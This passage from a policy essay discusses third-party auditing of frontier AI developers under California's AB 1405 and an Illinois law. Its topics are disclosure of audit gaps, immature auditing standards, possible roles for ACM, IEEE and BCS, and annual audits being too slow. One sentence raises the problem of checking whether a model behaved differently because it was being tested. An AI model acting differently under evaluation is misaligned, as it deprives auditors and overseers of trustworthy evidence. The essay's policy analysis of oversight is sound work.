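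California requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, whereas Illinois makes the company publish a redacted version. If Illinois adopted California's rule on gaps, readers could see when a company had kept an auditor away from something important. METR and Redwood Research already did something similar voluntarily when they reported that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

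The oldest objection is about standards. ACM made it in 1999 against licensing software engineers, and the California Chamber of Commerce made a version of it against AB 1405. The Chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that a register without them could breed distrust. The British government also said that standards for AI systems, and for those who assure them, were still developing. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* reports that the technical standards that would support certified processes are still few and narrow in scope.

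The Illinois law largely avoids the problem by having auditors check a company against its own framework. But it also requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy, where it refers to known standards for auditing financial statements. To audit a safety framework, they would need to know how many test records to examine, how to check that a model hadn't behaved differently because it was being tested, and how serious a failure must be to count as material. AB 1405 calls for auditors to use widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which is realistic but leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement.

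ACM, IEEE and BCS could do valuable work on these questions without a legislature's permission. If auditors adopted an IEEE standard, for example, California would expect registered auditors to follow it once it was widely recognised, and an Illinois court might treat it as generally accepted. The AICPA's code influences AI audits in California because accountants wrote it long before the state needed it. A computing body's standard could gain similar influence, though frontier companies would probably send engineers to help write it and could press for requirements that are easy to meet.

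Even with a good standard, annual audits would be too infrequent for the pace of the work. In a single month in 2026, OpenAI began releasing Astra and cancelled the launch of a successor. An auditor who comes once a year will mostly examine decisions that the company can no longer change.

The sponsors of the state laws seem to accept that the laws are not enough. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on frontier companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They didn't say who the third parties should be.
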